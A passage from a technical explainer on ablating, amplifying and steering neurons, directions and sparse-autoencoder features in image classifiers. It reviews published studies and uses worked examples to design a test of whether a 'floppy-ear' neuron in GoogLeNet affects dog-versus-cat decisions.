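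Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes single channels less selective and networks more robust to ablation. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that it reduces the largest drops in class accuracy, though their figures for networks with batch normalisation may be less reliable because they silenced units by zeroing the weights. A floppy-ear neuron may therefore matter less in torchvision's version of GoogLeNet, which has batch normalisation, than in the original.

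Zhou and colleagues saw an even stronger effect when they randomly switched off half the channels in the last convolutional layer during training. Single units in that layer mattered much less to any class, but units in the layer below mattered more. So training can spread a function over several neurons or concentrate it in a different layer.

### The ski resort experiment

A class may depend on several neurons, and Bau and colleagues tested how few account for most of a classifier's ability to recognise a class. They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they zeroed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell.

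The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The group then removed sets of units together, without retraining the network:

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

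The first column of results comes from a balanced two-way test, in which the classifier only decides whether a photograph shows a ski resort. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right on 364 of every 365 photographs. The balanced score averages the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes rejected, so always answering "no" scores 50%, as does guessing. If the classifier almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the first three scores correspond to recognising about 63%, 28% and 7% of the ski resorts. In that case, removing 20 of the 512 units would leave the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts.

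In the last row, with only 20 units left, the network gets nearly every other class wrong, and it may call many of those photographs ski resorts. It would still score about 78% if it recognised 90% of the ski resorts but also gave that label to 35% of everything else. The 20 units therefore carry most of the information needed to separate ski resorts from other scenes, but the remaining network isn't a working ski-resort detector in any everyday sense.

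Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on separate validation photographs, so luck in the ranking does not inflate these figures. The pattern held for the other scenes too. Removing the 20 most important units for each class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

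Removing the 20 units must have lowered accuracy on classes other than ski resorts. Misclassifying every ski resort image would lower accuracy over all 365 classes by at most 100/365, or 0.27 points, but removing the units lowered it by 0.7. The other affected classes are most likely scenes that also contain snow or mountains. Across the whole layer, units that ranked among the top four for many classes also matched a nameable object or part more closely than other units did. A floppy ear, for example, is a nameable part that helps in recognising many dog breeds.

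A second experiment by the group supports the ranking without removing any units. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way designed to make the network classify it as a bedroom. The activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, while those of units for beds, heads and sofas rose. In more than 1,000 photographs altered to fool the network, the units that changed most were those the ablations had identified as important for the original class or the false one. The ranking is therefore useful for more than predicting the effects of ablation, but these observed changes do not establish that the same units caused the wrong answers.

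### Pairs and groups of neurons

Bau and colleagues ranked units by the effect of removing each one alone, so their ranking could miss a unit whose loss another unit makes up for. Finding such units requires removing neurons together. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, using a very small network for handwritten digits with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second.

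Removing single neurons from the first layer had widely different effects. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points from 94.6%, and the network lost most of its ability to recognise the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of the digit 1. Four of the 20 neurons, including unit 6, made almost no difference when removed. Unit 19 was the easiest to interpret but mattered less than unit 12, which is consistent with the findings of Morcos and colleagues.

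When the group removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised after losing either unit alone. Removing the units one at a time would not have revealed this dependence. Removing two units together could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing unit 5 raised the share of 5s classified correctly by 3.14 percentage points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

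This network is too small to show how common such pairs are in GoogLeNet. Each of its 20 neurons has to contribute a large share of the computation, whereas mixed4d has 528 channels. The result does show that two neurons can be important even if removing either one alone has little effect. The obvious test for GoogLeNet's floppy-ear neurons is to zero each one, each pair and the whole set.

Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of channels with similar weights from VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The damage depended heavily on the layer. Two of the deeper layers were much more sensitive than the others, while removing 25% of the channels from one layer did hardly more damage than removing 10%. Accuracy again rose for some classes.

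They then retrained copies of the network that were missing a quarter of the channels in one of the two most sensitive layers. After a single pass through the training images, top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's top five answers) was within one point of its original level. In a longer run of repeated removal and retraining, the network lost about 80% of the channels in a layer but ended less than four points below its original accuracy. The removed channels had mattered before retraining, but training could replace most of what they did. Any claim that a classifier "needs" a floppy-ear neuron should therefore specify whether retraining is allowed.

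Removing groups of neurons also helped to explain why selectivity alone had predicted damage poorly. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted each layer's neurons by how much more strongly they fired for a chosen class than for others, and by how strongly they fired on average. They divided each layer into 16 equal groups, with four levels of activity within each of four bands of selectivity, and zeroed one group at a time. They tested AlexNet on 50 ImageNet classes, and VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 on eight.

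Damage was measured by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. For example, if "bookcase" ranked first for a photograph of a bookcase before the ablation and 41st afterwards, the damage was 40 places.

In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG-16, few other groups had much effect. The damage varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and most active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a small bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer.

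Hayne and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to identify the class from each group's activations. The probes did well both with neurons that fired strongly for the class and with neurons that fired more for other classes, but removing the second group had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. A probe can use any difference in activation, whether or not the later layers use it. Telling dogs from cats using a channel's activations would therefore not prove that GoogLeNet uses those activations to tell them apart.

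The earlier disagreement may arise partly because tests of selectivity alone group strongly and weakly active neurons together, which averages large effects with small ones. But the ablation method may also contribute to the pattern. Hayne and colleagues set each ablated neuron to zero, which is a bigger change for a strongly active neuron and may be an abnormal value for one that is active on most images. Repeating the experiment with mean or resampling ablation would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the class.

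### Training a network to be less selective

All these ablations test networks that have already learned to use their neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that such tests cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{selectivity}}$$

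The last factor is class selectivity, averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. The average excludes the output layer, since a classifier's outputs have to be selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective neurons, a positive $\alpha$ encourages them, and zero gives ordinary training. The pair trained 20 networks for each setting.

After ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the 18-layer network ResNet18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was no different from that of the ordinary networks. Reducing selectivity further lowered accuracy.

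On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity in a 20-layer network did not improve accuracy. Cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 left accuracy unchanged, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Encouraging selectivity always reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

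The networks might have moved their selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of neurons, which the added term does not measure. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, so it had not simply moved from single neurons to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it barely changed, so combinations of neurons close to the output could still separate the classes about as well as before.

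In a blog post on this research, Meta AI (2020) illustrated class selectivity with neurons that fire most strongly for Labrador retrievers, but did not report ablating any of them. It compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. It also reported that less selective networks coped better with blurred and noisy images but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones.

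The exhaust comparison claims more about individual neurons than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify well with neurons that are much less selective, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective neurons it has. A classifier trained to work without a Labrador neuron is a different network from one that learned to rely on that neuron and then had it removed. The bed and ski resort results are evidence that some scene networks do use their selective neurons.

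Leavitt and Morcos also report that earlier ablation studies conflicted. By their account, Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity seemed unhelpful when they removed neurons one at a time, but helpful when they removed many in succession. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that redundancy between neurons could explain the difference.

### Guacamole and single weights

The largest single-neuron effect in these studies was an 84% fall in accuracy on ImageNet's "guacamole" class. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, after silencing a unit in a network's last convolutional layer. Their method had described the unit as responding to "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado".

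The effect is striking, but guacamole is a favourable case because it has a distinctive colour and texture, and no other ImageNet class is as close to it as the Labrador is to the golden retriever. The unit is also in the last convolutional layer, with few steps between it and the class scores, whereas a floppy-ear neuron in mixed4d has three modules above it. The example was chosen to show how much a well-described neuron can matter, and it doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

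Zhao and colleagues silenced units by setting their weights and biases to zero, and their ablation tests included AlexNet and a ResNet. If the guacamole unit belongs to the ResNet, which has batch normalisation, part of the damage could come from a constant signal that the zeroed channel still outputs.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" for a single weight, one number in a filter, so this more recent paper studies something different from the earlier work, despite its title. A 3×3 filter that reads 256 channels has 2,304 of these weights. As they point out, setting one to zero removes one connection and leaves the channel working.

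The group ranked all the weights in each network by size, and separately by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size is only a weak guide to its importance.

Disturbing many large weights did far more damage than disturbing the same number of random ones. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random 10%. Dividing the weights lowered it by 79 points, compared with 3 for the random set. The first comparison is fairer, because dividing changes large weights by more than small ones.

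After the group removed the largest 10% of weights, the network did not fully recover even with retraining. In the ResNets, most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the damage. Its abstract reports accuracy 10% to 20% below normal, but its results section reports that the ResNets fell to about chance level on CIFAR-10. The paper also gives no estimates of random variation, and notes that the effects of removing one weight from a large network are close to noise.

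In a dog-cat experiment, these findings can help only with choosing which units to test. A single large weight from a floppy-ear neuron to a dog-head neuron would be weak evidence that the connection matters. The total size of a channel's weights may be a better guide, since Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted both the overall and the class-specific damage from removing a unit.

### From scenes to dogs and cats

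The bed unit is the closest parallel to a floppy-ear neuron, because beds appear in several types of scene just as floppy ears appear in several breeds. The scene results therefore make it plausible that a floppy-ear neuron matters to some dog breeds, but they do not show how much it affects the choice between dogs and cats. Class accuracy also falls when the network mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, so accuracy for one breed can drop sharply without the network classifying any more dogs as cats.

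The balanced test that Bau and colleagues used to separate ski resorts from everything else would be easy to adapt to dogs and cats. A researcher could count each photograph as a dog if its dog-cat log-odds are positive and as a cat if they are negative. The two classes would have to be balanced, because a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right on 96% of the dog and cat photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

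The result would also be imprecise with only 250 cat photographs. Each cat photograph whose classification changes moves the balanced score by 0.2 points, as much as about 24 dog photographs would. Removing a single neuron might change the answer on only two or three cats, too few to distinguish its effect reliably from that of a matched control, even if the removal shifts the log-odds on all 250.

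## Amplifying units and intervening on combinations of units

Removing a neuron tests whether its signal is necessary for the classifier's decision, while amplifying it tests whether more of the signal is enough to change that decision. If increasing a floppy-ear neuron's activation on a photograph of a tabby makes the classifier rank "Labrador retriever" above "tabby", the signal can change the answer even without a dog's snout or fur in the picture.

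### How much amplification it takes

The effect of amplifying a neuron depends on how far the researcher raises its activation, so one value isn't enough to measure it. A dose-response curve, borrowed from pharmacology, shows the effect over a series of values. The researcher multiplies the neuron's activation by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 2 or 3, runs the remaining layers each time, and plots the dog-cat log-odds against the multiplier. If the neuron's activation is zero on a cat photograph, multiplying it changes nothing, so the researcher has to set it to fixed values instead, such as the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of its nonzero activations, at the positions that cover the cat's ears.

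Suppose one floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4, a second has an activation of 3, and a pooling step passes on only the larger value. Each unit of activation it passes on adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

| Multiplier | First neuron | Signal passed on | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
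| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 20.0 |

Zeroing the neuron lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, because the second neuron compensates, but doubling it raises them by 2.0. The reverse can also happen. If a floppy-ear neuron has already silenced a cat-face neuron, doubling the floppy-ear neuron changes nothing, while zeroing it lets the cat-face neuron fire. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests could easily dismiss a neuron that matters.

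In the last row of the table, the neuron would turn nearly any photograph into a dog, but this proves very little. Above mixed4d, GoogLeNet consists of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling steps and a final weighted sum, all of which are linear or made up of linear pieces. As one channel's signal $a$ grows and everything else stays fixed, each logit therefore follows a series of straight lines and ends on a last one:

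$$z_c(a) = \alpha_c + \beta_c\,a \qquad \text{for all sufficiently large } a$$

With enough amplification, the classifier picks the class with the largest slope $\beta_c$, whatever the photograph shows. For example, a channel that detects grass might have a slightly larger slope for "beagle" than for any other class, and amplifying it enough would make the classifier label every cat photograph "beagle".

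The researcher should check whether the classifier's answer changes within the range of activations that real photographs produce. If the neuron in the table never exceeds 7 on any photograph, only multipliers up to 1.75 are informative. The researcher should also raise matched controls to the same percentile of their own activations. Even a value within the normal range can be unusual in context, since few training photographs will have combined a strong floppy-ear signal with a cat's face.

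Training can also set how much to scale each neuron. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied two vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They selected neurons that seemed to matter for a task, froze the model, and trained one multiplier for each selected neuron. They report improvements on all four tasks, which included answering questions about pictures and reading text in them. A trained multiplier can be below 1 as well as above it, so the improvements do not show that amplifying every selected neuron helped.

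### Adding doors to generated buildings

Besides their scene classifier, Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. In one that produces outdoor scenes with churches, they found 20 units associated with doors and amplified them at chosen places in the picture.

Doors appeared on the buildings, and their size, shape and style depended on where the group activated the units. Activating the units over a window could produce a door, but activating them over a tree or in the sky did not. The group also removed 20 tree units, which erased more than half of the tree pixels from the generated images. The network then filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

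The later layers evidently combine the door signal with its surroundings. If a classifier's layers do the same, adding a floppy-ear signal to a patch of sky might have no effect, even though adding it to an animal's head would. When amplifying a neuron does nothing, the researcher should therefore check where in the image it was amplified before concluding that the neuron is unimportant.

A generator's units fire before the picture exists and help to draw it, so a door unit is not detecting a door. A classifier's units respond to an existing picture, and intervening on them changes only the scores. The church experiment is good evidence that those 20 units together help to draw doors, but it gives no evidence that a classifier with a door detector would rely on that detector to recognise a church.

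### A car signal stored in dog neurons

Interventions on one neuron at a time rely on each neuron carrying one signal, which is not always true. In GoogLeNet, the layer mixed4d spreads a car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that networks use such superposition to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

Later layers can still tell a car from a dog, and an invented example shows how they could. On a dog, an ear neuron, a snout neuron and a fur neuron each output 3. On a car, the ear and fur neurons each output 2 and the snout neuron outputs 0. A car neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ear} - 2\times\text{snout} + \text{fur})$, which is 0 on the dog and 4 on the car.

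| Photograph and intervention | Ear | Snout | Fur | Car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Car, ear neuron zeroed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog, snout neuron zeroed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dog, ear neuron doubled | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Zeroing the ear neuron halves the car signal on a photograph of a car. Zeroing the snout neuron on a photograph of a dog produces a stronger car signal than a photograph of a car does. Doubling the ear neuron also creates a false car signal.

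Silencing one of mixed4d's dog neurons could therefore change the scores of classes such as "sports car" on photographs of cars, and perhaps of dogs. The dog-cat log-odds exclude those classes, but they could still shift if a false car signal inhibited dog classes more than cat classes. Neuron 4e:55, in the next module, poses the same problem because it responds to both cats and car fronts.

Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one weight represents 25 connections that cannot be considered separately.

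### Removing or adding a direction

If a feature is spread over several neurons, the researcher can intervene on the whole combination. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the list of all 528 activations at one position of mixed4d. A direction is a list $\mathbf{v}$ of 528 weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The sum of products $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, called the projection, measures how strongly the direction is present, and the intervention subtracts some or all of it:

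$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely, and a negative $\alpha$ amplifies whatever is already there. To add the direction where it is absent, the researcher uses $\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \beta\mathbf{v}$ instead.

In the three-neuron example, a dog activates all three neurons equally, so the dog direction is $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. Removing it from the dog's activations $(3,3,3)$ leaves $(0,0,0)$, which produces no false car signal. Removing it from the car's activations $(2,0,2)$ leaves about $(0.67, -1.33, 0.67)$, from which the car neuron still computes 4. Zeroing all three neurons would have removed both the dog signal and the car signal. However, removing the direction gives the snout neuron a value of −1.33 on the car, which a ReLU can never output.

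The usual way to find a direction is to average the activations over two sets of examples, $A$ and $B$, and take the difference:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_A - \boldsymbol\mu_B}{\lVert \boldsymbol\mu_A - \boldsymbol\mu_B \rVert}$$

The direction will contain every difference between the two sets. To isolate ear shape, $A$ should contain positions over floppy ears and $B$ positions over pointed ears, on otherwise similar dogs.

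The clearest disagreement between the effects of removing and adding a direction comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group tested multimodal language models, which learn from both images and text, on text-only questions. These models are not image classifiers, and the group intervened on a direction rather than a single neuron. For Chameleon-7B, the direction was the difference between the model's average representations of text and of images.

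Removing this direction at one early layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on navigation questions, which ask whether a list of movements leads back to the start, but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic questions. Restoring some of the signal in the next layer raised accuracy on the navigation questions by 8.0 points. Adding the same amount of the direction to every token (a word or part of a word) did not reliably help at any strength. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses differences in the signal between tokens, which a constant shift cannot supply. Adding a floppy-ear signal evenly across a photograph could fail for the same reason, even if the classifier depends on where the ears are.

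The size of the drop calls for some caution because the unaltered Chameleon-7B got only 41.2% of the navigation questions right in one of the group's runs. These questions have two possible answers, so this is worse than guessing, and some of the loss may come from the model giving no valid answer. Accuracy did not drop on the logic questions, which also have two answers, so a general breakdown is less likely.

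Results from their other models show why testing a single value of $\alpha$ is not enough. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on the navigation questions fell steadily until $\alpha$ reached about 0.6 and then changed little. In Liquid, raising $\alpha$ from 0.50 to 0.55 over a group of late layers widened the gap in damage between the two tasks from 5.6 to 40.0 points, and full removal damaged both tasks. In the largest Qwen3-VL model, removal improved the navigation score by 39.3 points, while accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell from 89.3% to 4.0%.

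A direction can also have an average well above zero, which causes the same trouble as zeroing a neuron that is always active. In part of the model BAGEL, one direction accounted for about half of the squared size of the activations, but for only 0.4% to 3.2% once the group subtracted the average. Removing the whole projection would mostly remove a constant. To avoid this, the researcher can replace the projection with its average $m$ over many images:

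$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} - m)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing directions has worked well for repairing vision transformers. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which classifies an image by scoring how well it matches a text for each class. Writing another class's name on the picture easily fools such models. They compared the same images with and without added text to find the connections that carry the misleading signal. At each component involved, they computed an average difference between the two versions and subtracted that direction wherever the projection onto it was positive.

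With large added text, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the attacked photographs rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, still below accuracy on clean ones, so the repair was incomplete. With text in a frame around the picture, attack success fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, and clean accuracy fell by seven points. Random sets of connections of the same size did not have this effect.

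The group also traced which connections matter for individual classes. The connections for "Pembroke", a corgi, overlapped far more with those for the Cardigan corgi than with those for "revolver". This suggests that removing a direction one breed depends on would often affect related breeds too.

### Learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Computing a direction from two sets of pictures requires knowing beforehand which difference to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once without labels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied one to a classifier that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy.

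The first step is to freeze the classifier and record its activations. Sharma used the last layer before the network averages over positions, which gives 768 activations at each of 49 positions. The autoencoder's encoder turns each list of 768 activations $\mathbf{x}$, after subtracting the average, into 8,192 feature activations:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

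The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list as a weighted sum of directions, one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each feature:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{8192} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\big[(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x})^2\big] + 0.01\,\text{mean}\big(|\mathbf{z}|\big)$$

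The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each position with only a few of its 8,192 features. To work out what a feature responds to, the researcher looks at the image patches that activate it most, which carries the same risks as it does for neurons. Sharma reports that Stevens and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that such pictures need support from controlled interventions.

To suppress feature $j$, the researcher sets $z_j$ to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the classifier. Decoding introduces small errors, so Sharma measured each effect against a run with the autoencoder in place but no feature suppressed. The researcher can instead subtract $z_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the original activations, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Both methods differ from removing the projection onto $\mathbf{d}_j$, which also takes away part of any other feature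 whose direction overlaps with $\mathbf{d}_j$. Suppression removes only what the encoder assigned to feature $j$.

Sharma picked eight features that looked interpretable, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 patches that activated it most and, for comparison, blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active.

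| Intervention | Average fall in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature suppressed everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |
| Strongest patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| 3×3 patches around it blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3×3 patches blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a feature everywhere had a measurable effect, but it was far too small to change any prediction. Blurring the surrounding region had an effect about 46 times as large, partly because a blur covers up to nine of the 49 patches and disturbs every feature in them. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over several features and positions.

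The features ranked differently under the two interventions. Blurring around the feature for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing, changed 54% of predictions, the most of any feature. Suppressing the same feature lowered the logit by only 0.012, the least of any. So if covering a dog's ears sharply lowers the Labrador score, that does not show that the feature used to locate the ears was responsible for the score.

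The random control is weaker than a matched one, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one photograph. Sharma also does not report how many features are active at once. If hundreds are active, removing one should have only a small effect, and suppressing a group of related features together would be more informative.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a web tool that shows which autoencoder features contributed to a CLIP prediction and lets the user rescale them. The slider runs from complete suppression to doubling, so the amplification is fairly modest. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the tool to investigate two faults in CLIP: text on a picture overriding what the picture shows, and a person's gender changing the predicted job. Seven of them mostly suppressed features and used amplification less.

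All eight participants corrected both faults, even those who had not identified what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Getting the desired output by moving sliders is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood the model. Participants also worried about side effects and whether a correction for one image would work on others. Most features may not be useful as controls. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10% to 15% of CLIP's autoencoder features could be steered to meaningful effect.

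### Whether another autoencoder gives the same result

Training the classifier fixes its neurons, but a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns different features if retrained from a different random seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its closest match from another training run.

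Li worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that other programs can use. For each of three combinations of layer and autoencoder size, Li trained five autoencoders and sampled 128 features from each. Every sampled feature was paired with a feature in each of the other four autoencoders, using the one-to-one matching whose directions agreed best overall. Li then subtracted each of the two features in turn and compared the changes in the encoder's output, $\boldsymbol\delta_1$ and $\boldsymbol\delta_2$:

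$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol\delta_2 - \boldsymbol\delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol\delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. An ablation carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just meet this threshold.

| Layer | Features in the autoencoder | Pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four others |
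|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li matched features to an autoencoder with random directions or shuffled the matches, so the agreement is not due to chance. But most ablations did not carry over at layer 6, the only layer from the middle of a network, where mixed4d also lies. The layer's depth may not be the reason, because its autoencoders also had the most features active at once, an average of 552.

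Similar directions do not guarantee similar ablations, because two features can point the same way and fire on different parts of an image. Li shows that the error at the edited layer, before the later layers run, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ measures how well the two directions agree, $\rho$ how well the two patterns of activation agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths match perfectly ($c = r = 1$) but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is too large to pass. Li found that this error predicted the outcome of the full test for nearly every pair.

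Li compared changes in an encoder's whole output, not in class scores, so the same ablations might agree more or less closely when measured by a single quantity such as the dog-cat log-odds. If suppressing a "floppy ear" feature shifts the log-odds, the researcher should still repeat the test with autoencoders from several seeds before attributing the result to the classifier.

### Neurons compared with learned features

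Learned features could separate signals that share neurons, such as those for dogs and cars in mixed4d. Language model researchers have widely preferred them to neurons for this reason. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents", which continues with "are" and not "is", and measured the gap between the logits of the two verbs. They looked for the smallest set of neurons or features that could preserve this gap when they replaced everything else with its average. If $m$ is the gap, the score for a set $C$ is

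$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every neuron or feature has its average value. A score of 1 means that the set preserves the whole gap. The group also checked that removing the set destroyed the gap.

Two changes made neurons work roughly as well as autoencoder features. Earlier studies had used the output of each block of neurons, after the model has mixed them together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the required sets about 100 times smaller. The second change replaced the usual attribution method with one that treats each nonlinear step as linear for the input at hand. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

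There are reasons to think this carries over to GoogLeNet. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual activations are useful units because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and GoogLeNet also applies a ReLU to each channel separately. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units from a scene classifier reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did. But random directions are a weak baseline because they aren't trained to capture anything.

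The result also concerns sets of about 200 neurons on a narrow grammatical task. It does not show that each of those neurons has one meaning, or that a single neuron can stand in for a single feature. A set of dog neurons in mixed4d could preserve the dog-cat log-odds very well and still carry part of the car signal. That may not matter much for predicting how an intervention changes the dog and cat scores, but it does matter for claiming that floppy ears are responsible.

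It makes sense to start the floppy-ear experiment with the channels, because anyone with the same copy of GoogLeNet can silence them in the same way. An autoencoder is worth the extra work if the channels respond to several things, or if silencing them disturbs unrelated classes. The researcher can then compare the two approaches by suppressing the floppy-ear channels and the floppy-ear features on the same photographs and recording all 1,000 logits. If suppressing the features shifts the dog-cat log-odds as much as suppressing the channels does but changes the "sports car" logit less, the features isolate the ear signal better.

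## Testing whether ear shape acts through the neuron

Ablating or amplifying a neuron can show that it affects the dog-cat log-odds, but not that it does so by signalling ear shape. Suppose a neuron in mixed4d outputs 4.0 on a photograph of a Labrador, and each unit of activation adds 0.25 to the log-odds. Zeroing the neuron lowers the log-odds by 1.0. If the neuron outputs 3.8 on a version of the photograph in which the dog has pointed ears, ear shape accounts for only 0.05 of that drop. The rest comes from something that both pictures contain, such as fur.

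Floppy ears count towards "dog" through this neuron only if ear shape changes the neuron's activation and that change moves the class scores on the same images. Suppose that in 50 close-ups, floppy ears raise the activation by 4, but the neuron's activation doesn't affect the class scores. In 50 full-body photographs, ear shape doesn't change the activation, but each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "dog". Averaged over all 100 photographs, floppy ears raise the activation by 2, and each unit adds 0.25. Multiplying these averages gives an estimated effect of 0.5, even though ear shape has no effect through the neuron in any of the photographs.

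### Splitting the effect of the ears

The test needs pairs of images that show the same animal in the same pose, light and surroundings, with floppy ears in one image and pointed ears in the other. Each pair takes four runs:

1. Run the floppy-ear image and record the log-odds and the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Do the same with the pointed-ear image.
3. Run the pointed-ear image again, with the neuron patched to its values from the floppy-ear image.
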